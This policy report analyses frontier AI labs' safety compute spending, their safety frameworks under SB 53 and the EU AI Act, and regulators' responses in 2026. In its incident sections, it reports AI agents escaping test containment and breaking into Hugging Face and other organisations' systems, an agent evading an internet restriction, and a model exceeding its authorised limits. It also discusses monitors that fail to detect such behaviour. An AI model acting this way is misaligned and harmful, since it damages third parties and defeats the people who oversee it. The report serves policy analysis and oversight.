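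Research that makes models both safer and more capable is harder to classify. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work because they think missing capability research is worse than including something harmless. Anthropic classified the work itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

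Anthropic calls both percentages conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also concedes that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The 6 percent might hardly change even if the company doubled its team of safety researchers.

The share could also rise without any increase in safety work. If agents began running half of a safety team's experiments, the team would do the same research with more compute and fewer hours of human labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI research spending, which would help distinguish this shift from a real increase in effort. Outsiders could make the same correction only if a developer published its safety staffing alongside its safety compute.

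### From percentages to dollars

Anthropic's S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. It reports compute and infrastructure spending of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. None of these is specific to safety, so converting the 6 percent to dollars requires an estimate.

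Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers, and an estimated cost for free users, from total compute spending. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The last row of the table applies July's 6 percent to both periods, which is a large assumption.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
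| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |
| Safety compute at 6 percent of the row above | $72 million | $356 million |

The $356 million is about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending and 2.2 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the period. The AI Futures Project's proposed 25 percent safety minimum applies to all of a company's compute, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is 4 percent rather than 6.

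The estimate could be wrong in several ways. The sample week came after the six months the estimate covers, and a single week may be unusual, for example because evaluators were rushing to test a model before release. The $5.93 billion includes internal uses of Claude that may have nothing to do with research. Safety researchers may also use older, cheaper chips, in which case 6 percent of the compute would be less than 6 percent of the cost. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

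Staff costs are additional. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the filing, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. The Future Society uses a salary of €425,000 a year for specialist testers. At that salary, Anthropic would need about 1,500 testers, more than a quarter of its staff, for six months of their pay to match the $356 million. Compute is therefore probably the larger part of its safety budget, unless its researchers earn several times that salary, which is possible.

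Some of the most expensive safety decisions involve neither compute nor extra staff. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. The sales lost to such a delay could exceed the cost of months of safety research, but a safety-compute figure wouldn't include them.

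The company also has reasons to describe its safety effort differently to different audiences. Reporting a high safety share helps the company when it asks the public and governments to support a slowdown, but investors may worry about spending that doesn't produce revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Compared with the cost of complying

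The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic had released ten such models in six months, compliance would have cost it about €14 million. If Anthropic's true safety share were a twentieth of what it reported, or 0.3 percent, its safety compute would still have cost about $18 million, roughly enough to cover compliance for all ten models.

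The Future Society counted mostly salaries and left out the compute used for tests, while the $356 million is all compute. Much of Anthropic's safety research may also have little to do with its legal duties. But the gap between the two figures is so wide that these differences probably don't matter much. The gap suggests that the legal minimum did not determine Anthropic's overall safety spending.

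A law can change what a developer does even if the developer already spends heavily on safety. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on interpretability, for example, yet give outside evaluators free access to its model only if the EU's Code of Practice required it. The cost of that access would be too small to notice in the company's accounts.

The €1.4 million figure leaves out most spending on safeguards and security, so the legal minimum could be much higher. If the Commission decided that an adequate defence against theft cost $500 million, the same law could make even a company like Anthropic spend more than it otherwise would. Without a figure from before the duties began, nobody can rule out that the laws, or the expectation of them, had already helped raise Anthropic's safety share to 6 percent.

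### OpenAI's pledge and the other developers

In 2023 OpenAI pledged far more, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both left the company and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had existed for less than a year. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, but it is now mainly useful as a warning about voluntary commitments. To check it, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of that went to the promised research. A law like SB 53 could help, because a large developer that put such a pledge in its safety framework today couldn't drop it quietly.

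Anthropic's 6 percent is a poor guide to what other developers spend. Epoch AI has estimated the computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which develops Grok). Those estimates could serve as rough denominators, but only the companies can report how much of that capacity goes to safety.

Companies also choose whether to publish their safety spending. Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first, so it had good reason to measure its safety share and to expect a respectable-looking result. A developer that spent 0.5 percent on safety would have much less reason to publish the number. The laws are most likely to constrain such a developer, so voluntary disclosures will tend to make the laws look less necessary than they are.

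### Telling the laws' effect from growth

Anthropic spent a total of $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Subtracting the first half's spending leaves $5.00 billion for the second half of 2025, when the EU's duties took effect. The company spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, when California's duties took effect.

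This series shows how fast the company is growing, but not how the share of compute used for safety changed. Safety compute rises almost fivefold in the table above only because the calculation applies the same 6 percent to a larger total, so the rise is not evidence that the laws worked.

Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint. The July figure dates from shortly before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, so later figures could allow a before-and-after comparison. But Amodei called for a slowdown soon after, and Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on one. A higher safety share in 2027 could easily be due more to a slowdown than to the Commission.

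A better test would compare a developer that takes on new duties with a similar one that doesn't. SB 53's revenue threshold could provide such a pair. Suppose two start-ups have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and one passes $500 million in revenue in 2026, so California's heavier duties apply to it from 2027. If its safety share then rises from 3 to 5 percent while the other's rises from 3 to 4 percent, the law's estimated effect is one percentage point. But so few developers are near the threshold that one company hiring a famous safety researcher could affect the result more than the law does.

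The largest developers took on the same duties at about the same time, so they have no obvious comparison group. Researchers could instead compare different kinds of work within each company. If outside evaluation increased sharply when the EU's duties began, while interpretability research, which the Code doesn't specifically require, grew at its usual rate, the law would be a likely cause of the increase.

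Dean and Larsen's proposal would produce much of the necessary data. Developers would log each computing job, including the chips and hours it used, and separate capability work from everything else. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest putting these disclosures first in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later somewhere with real legal liability, such as a company's financial reports.

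They designed this system to verify a slowdown, which is easier than measuring small changes in safety effort. In their example, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. They think extra precautions could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, auditors could easily confirm that fall but could miss a doubling of Anthropic's safety share. Figures from honest companies should be more accurate. If developers began publishing them in early 2027, researchers would have about a year of data before Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

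## What the published safety documents contain

OpenAI and Anthropic each met the new legal duties by writing a second safety framework and keeping the old one as a voluntary policy. The new documents cover more kinds of risk, but OpenAI's leaves out its strictest voluntary promise, to halt development of a model that becomes too dangerous. Both companies have added safeguards in response to dangerous capabilities, though mainly under their voluntary policies.

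### A second framework for regulators

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this evolved from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in 2023 and keeps as a voluntary policy.

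Anthropic's legal framework covers some risks that its voluntary one, the RSP, no longer does. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear threats among the risks it assesses under the legal framework, but the RSP has no thresholds for them. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to deal with cyberattacks, so the laws may have kept that risk in Anthropic's written commitments.

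OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). The document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework it prepares under the EU's Code. The company's voluntary policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which it first published in 2023 and revised in April 2025.

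| Subject | Voluntary framework (2025) | Legal framework (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Broadened |
| Biological and cyber thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | "Tier 2" and "Tier 3", in nearly the same words, with a new Tier 1 below them | Mostly renamed |
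| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but with no defined tiers | Added |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory | Expanded |
| Safeguards at each threshold | Listed | "Appropriate" to the model and its release | Made vaguer |
| Development at the top threshold | Halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No equivalent | Removed |

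OpenAI changed its definition of severe harm from thousands of deaths to about 50, but left its biological thresholds and its top cyber threshold the same. If the new definition had changed how OpenAI assesses danger, some of these thresholds would probably have changed too.

SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but not for breaking a separate voluntary policy. In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not promise to halt training. If OpenAI kept training a dangerous model without releasing it, it could break its voluntary policy and still comply with its SB 53 framework. The unpublished EU version may go further, and the AI Office can read it in full.

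Much of the legal framework is also optional. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and "may from time to time" run quick checks on a model. It doesn't say how many people or how much compute its safety teams will get.

A compliance document can be much more specific. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote a template for developers to adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It calls for quick checks at several points, including each doubling of "effective compute", which usually means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would trigger six of these doubling checks. The template also sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it solves half of the hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a developer would need security that could stop most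 thieves from stealing it. Even so, METR doesn't believe that following the template would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

OpenAI records its risk assessment of a model in a single report for both California and the EU, and publishes details in the system cards it was already releasing.

### From a threshold to safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take specified precautions. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard and add protections against misuse before it releases the model. A model that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen would reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it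 had worked out what safeguards to use.

These thresholds don't depend on training compute, but a law that enforces them can still make safety effort rise with scale if larger models have more dangerous abilities.

OpenAI went through all of these steps with its cyber threshold in 2026. In February it released the first model it treated as High, meaning the model could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

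OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

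On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It took these steps before formally classifying Astra as Critical on 1 September.

Finally, OpenAI had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical.

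The compute used for monitoring is the best available evidence that this kind of safety effort can rise with scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity being monitored. At that ratio, ten times as much activity would need about ten times as much monitoring, an elasticity of one. But the 20 percent is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

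The threshold was only one cause of the new safety work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI started much of the new monitoring and security work because of that incident, then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because of the threshold. OpenAI doesn't mention California's law or the EU's in its three posts about these measures. The law may still have limited OpenAI's choices, since releasing Astra with unacceptable risks would have broken a promise that California can enforce.

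The episode also shows that the developer has a lot of discretion. OpenAI's voluntary framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI writes that specification. It stopped only the Astra work that failed its new security rules, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it kept its original promise.

Astra also reached Tier 3, the top of OpenAI's published cyber scale. A more dangerous model would still be in Tier 3, where OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without listing any. The Code requires at least one tier that the developer's models haven't reached, so OpenAI will need to add one.

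### When developers rewrite their promises

OpenAI was rewriting its voluntary framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had previously loosened the framework in April 2025. Until then, it had promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The April 2025 version left room to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported.

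Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers had taken this as a promise to pause if necessary.

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. The first is that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

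The second reason is that governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. The third is that no company can meet the strictest standards alone. RAND's highest security level, for example, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it currently impossible to reach.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, Anthropic no longer promises to pace while its rivals race. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, argues that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force Anthropic to add very costly safeguards or pause.

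Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger protection against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. By April it had started several ambitious security research projects, which met one of those goals.

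Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. But they became more positive about the change, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy contained a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

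They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Such a promise in a legal framework would have been much closer to a safety budget than anything in the laws.

A developer can move a threshold as its models approach it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. If a model could do so, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, under which AI would have to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it didn't avoid the analysis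 altogether.

Something similar happened in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model and, in the same month, removed the standard's requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Not all later revisions have weakened the policy. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave a trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, was the fourth revision since February.

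SB 53 did little to restrain any of this. A developer that materially changes its legal framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's legal framework is a separate document from the RSP, so the rule presumably didn't apply to the RSP. Even if it had, Anthropic would have complied, because it published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. When Anthropic presented its legal framework in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", though they can still do so openly.

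Enforcement may also encourage vaguer promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and called the relevant wording in its voluntary framework ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's legal framework, published three months later, lists no specific safeguards for each tier, so it contains fewer promises that anyone could accuse the company of breaking.

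### What outside reviewers measure

Most outside reviews score the documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. xAI relies more than most on benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but may miss some dangers. In 2025, METR also found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies, though Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

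*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also tries to measure quality. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The promises that SB 53 makes enforceable are weak by the standards of those industries.

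These scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises, and a developer could raise its score just by writing a better document. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 describes its models as running in isolated environments with limited network access by default. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had to build much stronger isolation. The description may have been accurate, but readers had no way to know how well the isolation would work.

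There is less evidence about what companies do, and it comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index relied on what firms reported and found substantive testing for dangerous capabilities at only three of seven. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse.

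Even accurate reports are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) examines how the three leading companies define dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's High threshold describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold, but OpenAI looks at what the model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold.

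Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm:

expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm, totaling $100 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attacks to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, the total rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If the developer prevents 90 percent of that added harm by limiting access to vetted users, the model adds $20 million. A regulator could require stronger safeguards whenever the added harm exceeded a set amount, regardless of the model's training compute.

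The figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in global cyber harm a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other inputs as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. A common threshold looks more practical for AI that speeds up AI research, because the pace of progress can be compared with its earlier trend.

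### Which measures changed a decision

Tests, safeguards and security work most clearly affected release or training decisions. The companies attribute these measures to their voluntary policies or to the Hugging Face incident.

| Measure | Type | Reason the developer gives | Effect on release or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks | Documentation | SB 53 and the Code | None shown |
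| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Documentation | Its voluntary policy | None shown |
| Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse | Safeguards | Its voluntary policy | Required for deploying its more capable models since May 2025 |
| OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra | Testing | Its voluntary policy | Led to a delay and restricted access |
| OpenAI's isolated research environments | Security | The Hugging Face incident and its voluntary policy | Some Astra work stopped until it met the new rules |
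| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | Safeguards | The incident and its voluntary policy | Staff are expected to pause suspicious activity they can't explain within 30 minutes |

Anthropic's filters are the clearest case of a threshold making a developer do more, because the company says it built them to comply with its own policy. It activated them before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and before SB 53 became law. The laws might still have influenced the decision, since Anthropic knew they were coming.

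Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the Code require developers to give officials. The main difference is that Anthropic publishes the reports, with some redactions, so that outsiders can check its reasons for releasing a model.

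## The incidents and enforcement of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies then paused work that was probably worth far more than the estimated cost of complying with the laws. They did so mostly because of the break-ins. The EU's law mainly gave officials a way to demand information, and by early December the European Commission did not appear to have done more than ask questions.

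### The break-ins

Over the weekend of 11 July, about 700 agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they took tens of thousands of automated actions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

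On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, also cited loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

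OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under both laws. They had signed the EU's Code of Practice and published safety frameworks under SB 53. California could have sued either company at the time of the break-ins, but the European Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

### What the break-ins show about the safeguards

Containment failed at both companies. OpenAI's legal framework, published less than two months earlier, described isolated test environments with limited network access, but the company's agents still got out. The European Commission's AI Office had also spent a year discussing safety practices with providers in what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". Neither the documents nor the discussions ensured that the test environments were secure.

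Detection also failed, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters in November that companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Part of the difficulty, as Küsters explains in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that a monitor may be able to spot bad behaviour in a single agent's written reasoning, but raising a useful alarm across millions of such records is much harder.

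The duty to test may itself add to the danger. Under the Code, developers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as a real attacker could. For cyberattacks, that means running a very capable model that is trying hard to break into computer systems. A stronger model is more likely to find a security flaw in its test environment, so developers need better containment as their models improve. The estimates of compliance costs leave this out.

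The incidents can't show that the laws had no effect, because nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without them. A rise in known incidents might even mean the laws are working, if developers used to keep incidents secret. Outsiders also have limited evidence. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* complained that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible for it. The non-profit METR published an independent investigation in late August, but most of the other incidents seem to have no comparable public account.

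### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The Hugging Face attack is the best-known AI security incident so far. Küsters concludes that it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. This argument works for that model, but not for one that a developer tests before release, when the developer knows least about what it can do.

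A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a broader answer. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. If so, the Commission could investigate an escape but might struggle to act against a developer whose test environment was weak but had not yet failed. Companies may challenge this interpretation in court. Until a court rules, developers can't be sure how much secure testing the Act requires, which weakens its effect on spending on such testing.

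SB 53 is clearer about models used internally, because it requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks from them. Its incident reporting rules are narrower than the EU's. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no published figure for the damage is near $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived the company to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

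### What the companies did next

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Response | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Its own framework, because Astra might be Critical |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused training aimed at deploying its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the security work that followed |
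| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Apparently the breaches, which had happened during cyber tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A new incident on 20 September |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |

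OpenAI paused training because of something its agents had done, but news reports differ on what it was. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

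Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Of these, security is most clearly connected to the breaches. Paying customers care about reliability and privacy whether or not an agent escapes, so not all of the move counts as safety effort in the sense used here.

These responses were large compared with the cost of compliance. At The Future Society's rate of €425,000 a year for specialist testers, 150 engineers would cost about €64 million a year, 45 times its estimate of compliance costs for a model trained with 10^26 operations. Anthropic moved existing staff, so the real loss is whatever they would otherwise have built.

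The cost of OpenAI's pauses is harder to estimate. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the company spent $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, or about $350 million every two weeks. If the August pause left only a tenth of that capacity idle, it cost about $35 million. The figure would be lower if OpenAI used the chips for other work, but its compute spending has probably grown since 2025, and delaying a product also loses sales. No company would spend this much just to avoid one SB 53 fine of at most $1 million, though the EU's much larger fines are a more serious threat.

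### The first information requests

The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August, but the Commission wanted to start gently. It called dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Others wanted a firmer start, including Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. Touzet argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

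The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The best-supported date is 24 August, given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the regulator, so he was well placed to know. A legal guide on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The mistake may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 August.

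Most of the requests concerned copyright. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules, and sent safety questions to some providers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen said some of these providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October, and that several Chinese companies also received binding requests.

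The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The AI Office asked how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.
- **Outside evaluation.** It wanted to know how much access outside testers get and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers watch the use of their models after release.

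These subjects are sensible because containment and monitoring failed in July. The answers could also show whether developers give outside testers enough access, which the published frameworks do not show.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about the break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found those documents insufficient and used its formal powers, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts earlier reporting by Euronews. This is one of the few cases where compulsion visibly added to voluntary cooperation.

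### The follow-up in November

Every company answered, but the Commission still needed more information. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

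Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This could be because the companies didn't know about every case, thought the testing exemption covered some of them, or missed a deadline. Only a missed deadline would clearly be a breach, and Virkkunen didn't accuse either company of one.

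Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Commission is "investigating" both companies. This is true in the ordinary sense, but information requests come before any formal investigation. In November, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step.

The Commission can escalate in stages. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering. It can also evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures, restrict the model's availability in the EU and fine the provider. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. No evaluation, order or fine seems to have followed from the summer's incidents. In late November, Uuk described an open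 letter that was still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with these stronger measures.

Four months is a short time to build a case under a new law, and the Commission also has political reasons for caution. Soares notes that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Developers may reasonably think such threats make a fine under the AI Act less likely.

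### Whether regulators can check the answers

In July the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The compliance team has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. Anthropic moved slightly more engineers to security, reliability and privacy work than the entire AI Office employs.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. The Swiss-based think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Touzet suggests dealing with the shortage by concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. Compute would be a good first filter for deciding which companies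 get the most intensive checks.

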